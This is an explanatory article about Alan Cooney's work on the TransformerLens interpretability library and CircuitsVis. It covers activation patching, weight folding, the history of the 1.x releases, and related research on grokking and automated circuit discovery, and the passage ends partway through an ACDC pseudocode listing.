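# Alan Cooney's work on the TransformerLens interpretability library

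## What TransformerLens does and how Cooney came to it

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by examining its weights and internal values. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote it in 2022 after leaving the AI company Anthropic. Alan Cooney contributed code to it from its earliest packaged releases and wrote CircuitsVis, a companion library that displays a model's internal values in a notebook. Cooney later led the autonomous systems team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

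The library works mainly on GPT-type language models. These models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. They compute the scores through a stack of layers, and each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through all of them. In every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, a small network called the MLP transforms each position separately, and both add their output to the residual stream. The numbers and arrays that the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

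In an interview with Nanda for the podcast AXRP (2023), the host Daniel Filan gave two reasons for wanting to understand how models work internally. Developers could learn about a model's cognition before deciding whether to release it, and researchers could improve the science of deep learning.

### An open tool modelled on a private one

Nanda worked on Anthropic's interpretability team before starting independent research. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda recalled being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Hugging Face's libraries and the training package DeepSpeed were excellent for using and training models but offered very little help with reverse engineering them.

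According to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation for TransformerLens' central class, common model implementations make it fairly easy to extract a model's weights but much harder to extract its activations. Most of these models run in PyTorch, which lets users attach functions called hooks. But a PyTorch hook acts on a whole layer's input or output, so users may be unable to access a value computed partway through the layer.

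Anthropic's researchers had a tool for this, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *Garcon* (2021). It is a server that loads a model, across several graphics processors if necessary, and lets a researcher connect to it from a notebook. The model has named "probe points", and the researcher attaches a short function to one of them. When the model runs, the server passes that function the array computed at that point. The function can save the array or return a different one, which replaces the original for the rest of the computation. The interpretability team used Garcon for essentially all its work.

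Nanda credited Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garcon, and borrowed its central idea of named points inside the model but not its server. TransformerLens runs in an ordinary notebook, and Nanda argued for it partly on the grounds that many open problems can be studied with a small model in a free Colab notebook. The library was meant to shorten the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. Nanda first called it EasyTransformer, and TransformerLens' *Getting Started* warns that some changes since the renaming break code from that period.

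### Loading, reading and changing a model

A user begins a session by loading a model by name, as in `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")`. This call loads the published weights into HookedTransformer, the library's own implementation of the GPT architecture. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

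The next call, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a text and returns the logits together with an activation cache, a dictionary of the activations from that run. The user looks up an activation by name. For example, `cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]` holds the attention patterns of layer 0, the first layer, which show how much weight each head gives to each earlier token. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda displays this array with Cooney's CircuitsVis. Keeping every activation uses a lot of memory on larger models or longer texts, so the user can also save only selected activations and stop the run at a chosen layer.

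Each of these names also marks a hook point, a place where a user's function can read or change the activation. The function receives the current array and returns one of the same shape, which the model uses for the rest of the run. A function that returns nothing and doesn't modify the array only reads the activation. Calling `run_with_hooks` attaches these functions for a single run.

Nanda's simplest demonstration removes part of one attention head. As the model processes a 33-token sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, the hook function zeroes the value vectors (the content that a head passes along) of head 8 in layer 0. The model's loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of a little over four.

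Hooks stay on the model until something removes them. `run_with_hooks` clears them when it finishes, but an error midway can leave one in place, and every later result then comes from an altered model. Calling `reset_hooks` removes leftover hooks, and Nanda recommends trying it whenever odd bugs appear.

### A patching experiment on GPT-2 small

By zeroing a head, a researcher can learn that it matters for a text, but little about what information it carries. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher prepares two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one, then runs it on the other with a single activation copied in from the first run. If the output shifts, that activation carried information about the difference. Nanda attributes the technique to work by Kevin Meng and David Bau.

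The demo notebook applies it to a task that Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had studied in the same model. Both prompts open with "After John and Mary went to the store,". The clean prompt goes on "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the sensible next word is "John". The corrupted prompt has "John gave a bottle of milk to", which makes it "Mary". With the marker that the library puts at the start of a text, each prompt comes to 17 tokens, and only the token at position 10 differs. The cache for either prompt holds arrays of these shapes:

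| Activation | Shape | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the start of a layer | 1 × 17 × 768 | text, position, width |
| Queries, keys and values | 1 × 17 × 12 × 64 | text, position, head, head width |
| Attention pattern | 1 × 12 × 17 × 17 | text, head, reading position, source position |
| MLP neurons | 1 × 17 × 3,072 | text, position, neuron |

The logits, which `run_with_cache` returns separately, have the shape 1 × 17 × 50,257.

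The measure of success is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" at the final position. The model can evidently do the task. The difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary", and −2.738 on the corrupted prompt, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John".

A patch then takes a few lines. This one copies the residual stream at position 10, as it stands at the start of layer 5, from the clean run into the corrupted one:

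```python
_, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 10, :] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return resid

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_pre", patch)],
)
```

The share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores is

```
share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

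where each term is a logit difference. The denominator here is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. To take an illustrative number, a patched run with a logit difference of 2.5 would give (2.5 + 2.738) / 7.014, or about 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0 and one that restores the clean result scores 1, though a patch can also land outside that range.

Nanda repeats this for every layer and position, 204 runs in all, and plots the shares as a grid. The prompts differ only at position 10, so patching that position at the start of layer 0 is certain to turn the corrupted run into the clean one. The relevant information stays at position 10 until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final position, where the model uses it to predict the name.

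The grid shows where the information is, but a researcher needs finer patches to find out which heads move it and how. *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*, an Alignment Forum tutorial from January 2023, moves from the residual stream to single heads this way. It also patches from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether corrupting an activation is enough to spoil the answer. When a prompt names an Alex Hart and then repeats "Alex", copying in one residual-stream vector from a prompt about Alex Carroll raises "Carroll" to third among the predictions and drops "Hart" to rank 1,920. Both demonstrations use a few sentences. Wang and colleagues tested their full explanation of the John-and-Mary task for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and still reported gaps in it.

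### One implementation for many models

GPT-style models differ slightly in design and more in their published code. Nanda wrote a single implementation, HookedTransformer, that could load the weights of all of them, so every supported model has largely the same activation names and array layouts. For instance, the original GPT-2 packs a layer's query, key and value weights into one matrix, while HookedTransformer stores them as three arrays of shape 12 × 768 × 64, so a researcher can select a head by its index.

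As a result, an analysis written for one model can run on another after a change of model name. The demo notebook demonstrates this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. After finding them in GPT-2 small, Nanda loads DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half the layers, and runs the same code. According to the notebook, more than 40 models are available in this way.

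The library's source is hard to read because one class has to reproduce the quirks of every model family, using a collection of true-or-false settings that Nanda called "a bit of a mess". Nanda points newcomers to a separate Clean Transformer Demo, a minimal GPT-2 with the same internal structure and activation names. Another drawback is that `from_pretrained` accepts only models on the library's list, so it can't load a new architecture until someone adds support for it.

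### Weight processing

By default the library also rewrites a model's weights as it loads them, into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. The main target is layer normalisation, a step that GPT-2 applies each time a component reads the residual stream. For a residual vector x it computes:

```
x1 = x − mean(x)             centre
x2 = x1 / sqrt(mean(x1²))    normalise
x3 = x2 ⊙ w                  scale, entry by entry
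x4 = x3 + b                  shift
```

The vectors w and b are learned. (In practice a tiny constant under the square root prevents division by zero.) A linear layer with weights W and bias B always comes next, and its output is x4 W + B. Substituting for x4 gives:

```
x4 W + B = (x2 ⊙ w + b) W + B
         = x2 (diag(w) W) + (b W + B)
         = x2 W_eff + B_eff
```

Here diag(w) is the matrix with w along its diagonal, so W_eff is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w. The library stores W_eff and B_eff and discards the separate scale and shift.

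An example with two inputs and one output shows that folding doesn't change the output. Let x2 = (1, −1), w = (2, 3), b = (0.5, 0), W = (4, 1) and B = 1. Without folding, x4 = (2.5, −3) and the output is 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. Folding gives W_eff = (8, 3) and B_eff = 3, so the output is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8. Someone who read only W would think the first input had four times the weight of the second, but the true ratio is eight to three.

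The division in the second line can't be treated this way, because doubling x leaves x2 unchanged, and no matrix multiplication does that. According to *further comments*, the explanatory notes in the library's repository, researchers can mostly treat the divisor as a constant, but should take more care when the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the stream's size. A hook point exposes the divisor so researchers can check it or hold it constant.

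Three further rewrites are on by default. The first removes the mean from all weights that write to the residual stream, since the centring step would discard it. The second centres the final matrix that produces the logits, which shifts all logits for a position by the same amount and so doesn't change the probabilities. The third moves each head's value bias into a single bias for the layer. This works because attention weights sum to one, so the bias has the same effect whatever the head attends to. The rewriting doesn't change the model's predictions, but its intermediate values may differ from those of the original implementation. `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns the rewriting off. The same operations are now in a separate class, documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, and also apply to TransformerBridge, the newer system that wraps a Hugging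 Face model instead of reimplementing it.

Folding can reveal patterns that the original weights obscure. GPT-2 has no separate bias on its logits, but folding the last normalisation's shift into the final matrix creates one, which tracks how common each token is. It raises the logits of commas and "the" by a large amount and lowers those of rare tokens. The bias is also about 1.3 higher for "John" than for "Mary", whatever the prompt, which accounts for a fair part of the 4.276 logit difference in the patching example. This doesn't affect the restored share, because the bias adds the same 1.3 to all three logit differences and cancels out.

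### Cooney's route to the library

Cooney came to interpretability from business. According to his MATS alumni profile, *Alan Cooney*, he was an investment consultant and start-up founder whose company, Skyhook, was sold in 2023. He trained under Nanda at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. The OECD's speaker biography, also titled *Alan Cooney*, gives the same account in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. The MATS profile puts Cooney in the "Autumn 2022" cohort, next to a paragraph about the Summer 2022 one. "Autumn 2022" most probably refers to the round that began online on 7 November 2022 and moved to Berkeley in January 2023, in which Nanda was a mentor. MATS now calls that round Winter 2022–23, the label used in *Wes Gurnee*, its profile of another of Nanda's scholars. The summer round is unlikely because Nanda is not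 among the six mentors listed in its call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. TransformerLens, which Nanda had written, was less than a year old when Cooney began training under him.

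## Cooney's changes to the library and the 1.x releases around them

TransformerLens first appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, on 25 December 2022, about seven weeks after Cooney's probable start at MATS. Version 1.0.0 followed on 16 January 2023, according to the release dates in piwheels' *transformer-lens*. The project's release notes on GitHub list the pull requests in each version with their authors. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer reviews and merges.) Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a security company's copy of the notes, lists three by Cooney in early 2023, and Safety lists a fourth that December:

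- #122, "Add devcontainer support", in 1.0.0
- #140, "Bump ws-action-parse-semver", in 1.0.0
- #146, "Make project versioning clearer", in 1.1.0
- #463, "Clean up project config", in 1.12.0

Judging by their titles, all four concern how people develop, package and release the library, not how it analyses a model. They come from the notes for 0.2.0 to 1.2.2 and 1.11.0 to 1.17.0. The eleven releases from 1.3.0 to 1.10.0, between June and November 2023, may contain more. Cooney had probably also contributed before the first package came out, because he isn't among the first-time contributors listed in GitHub's notes for 1.0.0.

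### The development container

To change a library, a contributor needs a suitable version of Python, the library's dependencies, and the tools that run its tests. Small differences between machines cause errors unrelated to the code. A development container avoids most of these errors. It is a set of files in the repository that describes a complete environment, which an editor uses to build an isolated system with everything installed.

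At version 1.0.0 the TransformerLens README offered the container as a "one-click setup", either on the contributor's own computer through the editor VS Code or on GitHub's servers through Codespaces. The manual route was to install Poetry, a tool that manages a Python project's packages, and then run:

```
poetry config virtualenvs.in-project true
poetry install --with dev
```

People who only use the library don't need the container. It helps newcomers most, and the project had many. The notes for 1.16.0 alone list ten first-time contributors, though they don't record how many used the container. Version 3.0 replaced Poetry with a newer tool called uv, but the current guide, TransformerLens' *Contributing*, still offers the container in the same words.

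### From a tag to an installable package

When 1.0.0 came out, the README's instructions still installed the library from GitHub. This method fetches whatever the main branch contains at the time, so two people who use it a week apart can get different code. A numbered release on PyPI doesn't change, so `pip install transformer_lens==1.0.0` gives everyone the same files. By version 1.4.0, in July 2023, the README recommended the PyPI package instead.

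To make a release, a maintainer attaches a tag, such as v1.0.0, to one particular state of the code. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically, can then take the version number from the tag, build the package and upload it. The package page for 1.0.0 fits this account: Poetry uploaded the files from a Linux machine on Azure, the Microsoft cloud that GitHub uses for such jobs. The steps produce the following:

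```
tag       v1.0.0
version   major 1, minor 0, patch 0
files     transformer_lens-1.0.0.tar.gz             source code, 70.3 kB
          transformer_lens-1.0.0-py3-none-any.whl   ready to install, 74.6 kB
```

The second file, a wheel, is the one pip normally installs. The "py3-none-any" in its name means it works with any Python 3 version on any operating system.

Cooney's #140 is part of this process. The "bump" in its title means an update to a newer version of ws-action-parse-semver, a GitHub Action that splits a version string into its major, minor and patch numbers. This is routine upkeep, but if a step like this fails, users see a new release on GitHub that they can't install. This may have happened with version 1.2. Its tag, v1.2, had two numbers instead of three, which a strict parser rejects. piwheels has no package for 1.2 and goes from 1.1.1 to 1.2.1.

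The aim of #146 is less clear, since the notes give only its title. The numbering was confusing at the time because the README for 1.0.0 directed people with old EasyTransformer code to a tag named v1, just as the renamed library reached version 1.0.0. Cooney's change came out less than three weeks later, on 4 February 2023, and may have addressed this confusion or something else.

### Why dependencies vary with the Python version

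The clean-up in #463 was the only change in 1.12.0, which came out on 11 December 2023. A project's configuration holds its name, the settings of its development tools and its dependencies, meaning the other packages it needs and the versions of them it accepts. When someone installs TransformerLens, pip reads these rules and looks for a set of versions that satisfies all of them. Ecosyste.ms' *transformer-lens*, a package database, gives these among the rules for 1.12.0:

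```
numpy >=1.20,<1.25             on Python 3.8
numpy >=1.24                   on Python 3.9 to 3.11
numpy >=1.26                   on Python 3.12
torch >=1.10, !=2.0, !=2.1.0   on any version
```

The project needs three rules for NumPy, the standard package for numerical arrays, because each NumPy release supports only certain versions of Python. Version 1.25 dropped Python 3.8, and 1.26 was the first to support Python 3.12. Requiring 1.26 for every Python version would therefore stop anyone on Python 3.8 from installing the library, while requiring a version below 1.25 would stop anyone on Python 3.12.

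In 1.0.0, every dependency had an upper version limit, according to Ecosyste.ms, and PyTorch had to be below 2.0. Upper limits protect users from a future dependency release that breaks the library, but they stop people from installing it alongside newer packages. By 1.12.0, most of the limits were gone. Cooney may have removed some of them, but other people also edited the dependencies in the eleven months between the two releases. In 1.2.1, for example, dkamm switched from torchtyping, a package for annotating arrays with their shapes, to jaxtyping.

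Arthur Conmy changed the PyTorch version requirement in 1.11.0, after jettjaniak pointed out a problem on MPS, the system PyTorch uses to run on Apple's graphics chips. According to the release notes, anyone on PyTorch 2 would need at least 2.1.1. But the requirement in 1.12.0 excludes only 2.0 and 2.1.0, so PyTorch 2.0.1 still satisfies it.

Contributors also use a lock file, in which Poetry records the exact version of every package. In 1.2.1, rusheb added an automatic check that this file matches the configuration. Other people also did the documentation and testing work in these releases. Joseph Bloom set up the documentation site and test coverage reports in 1.2, and rusheb then separated the unit tests from the acceptance tests.

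### What the 1.x releases added

The table lists the main 1.x releases outside the gap from 1.3.0 to 1.10.0, with authors listed by GitHub user name. Cooney is alan-cooney, and Nanda is neelnanda-io.

| Release | Date | Main changes | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 16 Jan 2023 | Development container; permanent hooks | alan-cooney; derpyplops |
| 1.1.0 | 4 Feb 2023 | Clearer versioning; activation patching tools | alan-cooney; neelnanda-io |
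| 1.2.1 | 19 Mar 2023 | Switch to jaxtyping; separate test groups | dkamm; rusheb |
| 1.2.2 | 24 Apr 2023 | Pipeline parallelism; new Pythia models | 13 people, thanked jointly |
| 1.11.0 | 29 Nov 2023 | Llama 2 numerical fix | obalcells, with andyrdt |
| 1.12.0 | 11 Dec 2023 | Project configuration | alan-cooney |
| 1.12.1 | 17 Jan 2024 | Qwen | Aaquib111, with andyrdt |
| 1.13.0 | 23 Jan 2024 | Mistral 7B; CodeLlama 7B | Felhof; YuhengHuang42 |
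| 1.14.0 | 28 Jan 2024 | Folding for RMS normalisation | collingray |
| 1.15.0 | 28 Mar 2024 | Phi and Gemma; Qwen1.5 | cmathw; andyrdt |
| 1.16.0 | 28 Apr 2024 | Llama 3; Mixtral and Yi | joelburget; collingray |
| 1.17.0 | 30 Apr 2024 | HookedSAETransformer | ckkissane |

Version 1.2.2 added pipeline parallelism, which spreads a model's layers over several graphics processors so that researchers can load models too big for one. Safety's copy of the release notes includes a group acknowledgment of contributors, but Cooney isn't among them. Version 1.17.0 added HookedSAETransformer, which lets users insert sparse autoencoders into a model. These are separate networks that break activations down into features that are easier to interpret.

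Nanda warns about leftover hooks in his demo notebook. A small fix by Joel Burget in 1.1.0 made `run_with_hooks` remove its hooks even when an error interrupts the run. Users still have to manually remove any permanent hooks they add, an option since 1.0.0.

From late 2023, most new features added support for more models. Support for Mistral 7B came about four months after the model's release in September 2023, and support for Llama 3 came ten days after its release. Initial support could be incomplete. Five days after the library added Mistral 7B, for example, collingray limited the model's input to about 2,000 tokens.

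The same contributor extended weight processing to newer models in 1.14.0. Llama and Mistral use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its root mean square but skips the centring and the shift in GPT-2's version. With x2 now the divided vector and the other symbols as for GPT-2, folding becomes:

```
(x2 ⊙ w) W + B = x2 (diag(w) W) + B
```

Only the weights change. There is no shift to move into the bias.

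### The Llama 2 error

A mistake in a reimplemented model usually produces no error message. The model still loads and writes plausible text, but researchers end up studying a slightly different network from the one they intended. TransformerLens's version of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in July 2023, had this problem. Its logits were off by around 1 until release 1.11.0, which included a fix by obalcells. The release notes list the remaining error as around 0.0001 and also include thanks to andyrdt.

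How much that matters depends on the gaps between logits, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

```
p(A) / p(B) = exp(logit A − logit B)
```

Suppose the original model gives token A a logit of 10.0 and token B a logit of 9.5. A is then exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as B. If each logit in the copy can be off by 1 in either direction, the gap could be anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5, so B could be up to about 4.5 times as probable as A, or A up to about 12 times as probable as B. If the errors are at most 0.0001, the ratio stays within 0.02 per cent of its true value. These are worst-case figures, because errors common to all the logits cancel out.

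Patching experiments would also become less accurate. In the John-and-Mary example, the clean and corrupted logit differences were 7.014 apart, so an error of 2 in the patched logit difference alone would change the restored share by 2 / 7.014, or about 0.29.

The notes don't give the cause of the Llama 2 error, but one wrong constant can cause significant errors. RMS normalisation divides a vector x by sqrt(mean(x²) + ε), where ε is a tiny constant like the one in GPT-2's normalisation. For a vector with a mean square of 0.0001, the divisor is 0.01005 when ε = 0.000001 and 0.01049 when ε = 0.00001. The larger ε therefore shrinks the output by about 4 per cent, and every later layer works from the altered values.

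The way to catch such errors is to run the same tokens through both versions and find the largest difference:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2")
copy = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2", device="cpu")

tokens = copy.to_tokens("After John and Mary went to the store,")
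error = (copy(tokens) - original(tokens).logits).abs().max()
```

The comparison requires loading the weights without processing, an option that lukasberglund added in 1.2. The default processing shifts the logits, so even a perfect copy would appear wrong.

Running this check automatically on Llama was difficult because the models were so large. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer who became the library's primary maintainer in April 2024, explained in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project already tested the smaller models in each family, but that even the smallest Llama had 7 billion parameters. One idea was to test a miniature Llama with random weights, which would show whether the code still behaved consistently but would be less accurate than testing the full model. Meyer also planned to have contributors submit a table comparing their logits with Hugging Face's whenever they added a model.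 The project could store those values and recompute them later to catch errors introduced by changes to the code.

The problem continued after the Llama 2 fix. In July 2024, version 2.2.0 included two changes by Burget that made the MLP code and the GPT-2 implementation match Hugging Face's exactly. Until then, even GPT-2, the model in Nanda's demonstrations, hadn't matched exactly. Everyone was urged to update immediately, according to Safety's copy of the release notes. More accuracy fixes followed in 2.9.0 that November. TransformerBridge, in version 3.0, avoids much of this work by running the Hugging Face model itself.

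### Version numbers and broken code

Under semantic versioning, users can judge from the version number alone whether an update is safe. Meyer set out how this applies to TransformerLens. A bug fix raises the last number, an addition raises the middle one, and removing anything that users' code could rely on raises the first. That covers functions, their parameters, and the keys used to look up data. If the library renames an activation, a line such as `cache["old_name"]` fails, even though the model still computes the same thing.

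The 1.x releases didn't follow this rule, and Meyer confirmed that the project had never officially adopted it. While updating old demos in spring 2024, Meyer found a handful of breaking changes, mostly renamed keys, and concluded that code written for 1.0 might not run on 1.17 without edits. Meyer didn't try to trace them all. For example, the release notes show that Nanda wrote a demo of attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, for version 1.1.1, and that Meyer locked the demo to that version in 1.16.0.

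The version numbers were also unreliable in less harmful ways. Version 1.12.0 contained only Cooney's configuration clean-up but raised the middle number, which normally signals a new feature. The next release added the whole Qwen family of models but was numbered as a bug fix. Version 1.2.2 was also numbered as a bug fix, so users could not tell from the number that it introduced pipeline parallelism and stopped the activation cache from moving arrays between devices by default.

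These failures are only a minor criticism of Cooney's versioning work. A parser can check that a tag has three numbers, but a person has to review the changes to notice that one renames a key, and the notes don't connect Cooney with any of the renames. Numbered packages also let users whose code broke go back to the version it was written for, as Meyer did with the demo. Still, if #146 was meant to make the version numbers a guide to compatibility, it didn't succeed.

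Meyer released 2.0 at the end of May 2024 and promised that code written for it would work throughout the 2.x releases. Renamed keys are to keep working under their old names until the next major version. Meyer also separated finished releases from work in progress. During 1.x, every pull request had gone into the main branch. The documentation was built from that same branch, so the website often described functions that weren't yet in the released package.

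## CircuitsVis and the research done with these tools

Cooney's best-documented work for TransformerLens users is CircuitsVis, a separate package for displaying interactive visualizations in Python notebooks and on web pages. According to Ecosyste.ms' *CircuitsVis*, its repository dates from 5 November 2022, two days before the start of the MATS round that Cooney probably joined. The README's citation names Cooney and Nanda, but the package metadata in ClickHouse's *circuitsvis* lists Cooney as the only author.

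### From the cache to the screen

In the main TransformerLens demo, CircuitsVis provides the first picture of the inside of a model. Nanda runs GPT-2 small on a 33-token sentence, takes the attention patterns of layer 0 from the activation cache, and passes them to a CircuitsVis function together with the text of the tokens:

```python
pattern = cache["pattern", 0, "attn"]        # shape 12 × 33 × 33
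cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(text), attention=pattern)
```

The array holds a 33 × 33 grid for each of the layer's 12 heads, or 13,068 numbers in total. Each row of a grid belongs to the token that receives information and each column to a token that supplies it. Tokens in GPT-2 can't receive information from later tokens, so everything above the diagonal is zero, which leaves 561 weights per head.

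The Python function doesn't draw anything itself. It writes a short piece of HTML containing an empty box and a script, and the notebook displays the result. In simplified form:

```
<div id="circuits-vis-1"></div>
<script type="module">
  import { render, AttentionPatterns } from "circuitsvis"
  render("circuits-vis-1", AttentionPatterns, { tokens, attention })
</script>
```

The browser downloads the CircuitsVis JavaScript from a public server. React, a framework for building web interfaces, then uses the tokens and weights to fill the box. The reader sees the sentence and a small grid for every head, with a larger grid at the top left. Hovering over a head or token selects it, and clicking locks the selection.

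A CircuitsVis attention plot is most useful when the reader knows what pattern to look for. To find induction heads, Nanda feeds GPT-2 small ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, and measures how strongly every head attends to the token 49 places back, which is the one that followed the current token's earlier copy. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. Nanda then plots that head's attention on a shorter sequence of 20 random tokens repeated once, and the grid has a diagonal stripe 19 places back. CircuitsVis takes three-dimensional arrays, so the code reshapes the 40 × 40 grid to 1 × 40 × 40.

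A head can look quite different on ordinary text than on prompts a researcher has chosen. Anthropic's interpretability team gave this as a reason for building HeadVis, a 2026 tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread. HeadVis adds statistics from a broad range of text to the attention patterns. The stripe in Nanda's picture is good evidence that head 5 can do induction, but a test on random tokens can't show what else the head does.

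### What CircuitsVis took from PySvelte

According to TransformerLens's main demo, CircuitsVis is based on PySvelte, an Anthropic library that also put web visualisations into notebooks. The public version of PySvelte had only one visualisation, for attention patterns, and nobody maintained it. A developer's note on GitHub, written when TransformerLens was still called EasyTransformer, says PySvelte compiled its web code on the user's machine, which made it slow and meant it needed Node, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. It was also difficult to install in Colab, where much of Nanda's audience worked.

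The developer had started a replacement of about 150 lines that avoided compilation. CircuitsVis kept the compilation step, but an automatic process builds the package whenever a maintainer makes a release, so users only download finished code. This is less convenient for contributors, who need tools for both JavaScript and Python, and whose new visualisations reach the public server only with the next release. Like TransformerLens, the project offers them a development container.

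CircuitsVis replaced PySvelte quickly. An early copy of the TransformerLens demo already uses it and mentions PySvelte only as a backup. The copy still imports torchtyping, which TransformerLens dropped in March 2023, so it probably dates from the package's first few months.

Callum McDougall, who writes interpretability tutorials, made a fork of CircuitsVis (a separate copy for further development). The attention code in AMICI, a package for analysing gene-expression data, is adapted from that fork. The PyPI page for *pattern-lens* describes a tool that saves attention figures from TransformerLens models and displays them side by side, which helps when comparing many heads or models. As of March 2025, the CircuitsVis repository was last changed on 18 December 2024.

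### The sparse autoencoder library

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each feature will respond to only one.

The repository for Cooney's library dates from 27 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sparse Autoencoder*. It belongs to the ai-safety-foundation organisation, and its README lists no authors. But the README's status badges link to Cooney's personal GitHub account, as CircuitsVis's do, so the project probably began there.

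By default the library follows *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published earlier that month. For an activation x, the calculation is roughly:

```
f    = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)      features
x̂    = W_dec f + b                      rebuilt activation
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|             error plus sparsity penalty
```

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The library also keeps every column of W_dec at length 1. Without this constraint, the network could shrink the penalty almost to nothing without becoming any sparser. For example, a feature with value 4 and column (1, 0) adds (4, 0) to the rebuilt activation and incurs a penalty of 4λ. A feature with value 0.04 and column (100, 0) adds the same vector but incurs a penalty of only 0.04λ.

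The package trains the autoencoder on activations from a TransformerLens model. It streams text from Hugging Face, splits it into tokens, shuffles it and runs it through the model. A hook collects the chosen activations, which the package stores in memory or on disk. The autoencoder is ordinary PyTorch code, and a researcher can replace one component without rewriting the rest. The resampler, a separate component, reduces the number of "dead" neurons, which never activate.

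Development had paused or stopped by mid-2024. The last recorded change was on 1 April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms listed 14 open issues on 10 July. TransformerLens now directs users to a different package, SAELens, for work with sparse autoencoders.

### How a small network adds

The gallery in the TransformerLens documentation lists eight pieces of research "involving" the library, all from 2023, and two examples from users. Nanda is an author of five of the eight, and Cooney is not an author of any.

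In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated why some networks "grok", meaning that they first memorise their training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, learn the general rule. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data.

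By examining the trained weights and activations, the researchers worked out the whole algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its size, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does so at five frequencies k, using the angle w = 2πk / 113 for each step from one number to the next:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

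logit(c) ≈ weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. For the candidate answer c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1 and, with equal weights, add up to 5. For c = 8, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −1.97. A single frequency would separate neighbouring answers poorly, but the sum of all five is much higher for the right answer.

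The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Altering the network gives stronger evidence. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

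They could then follow the algorithm during training using two measures. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five frequencies, and excluded loss measures how well it does on the training data without them.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
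| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The networks develop the general method gradually, while their test performance is still poor. Test performance improves suddenly when weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removes what the networks had memorised. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

The measures depend on knowing the final algorithm, so they don't carry over to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when the jump would come. The algorithm isn't universal, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for modular addition.

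It is unclear how much TransformerLens contributed to this study. The acknowledgements list PyTorch, NumPy, Pandas, einops and Plotly, but not TransformerLens. The experiments needed operations that the library offers (reading an activation, replacing it and measuring the loss), and Nanda was working on both the study and the library at about the same time.

### Searching for circuits automatically

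*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) has a closer link to TransformerLens, which it cites. The researchers wanted to automate the slowest part of finding a circuit, the long series of patching experiments used to identify which connections in a model matter for a task.

Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. The user provides prompts that bring out the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

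```
H = all edges in the model
for each component v, from output to input:
    for each edge w → v in H:
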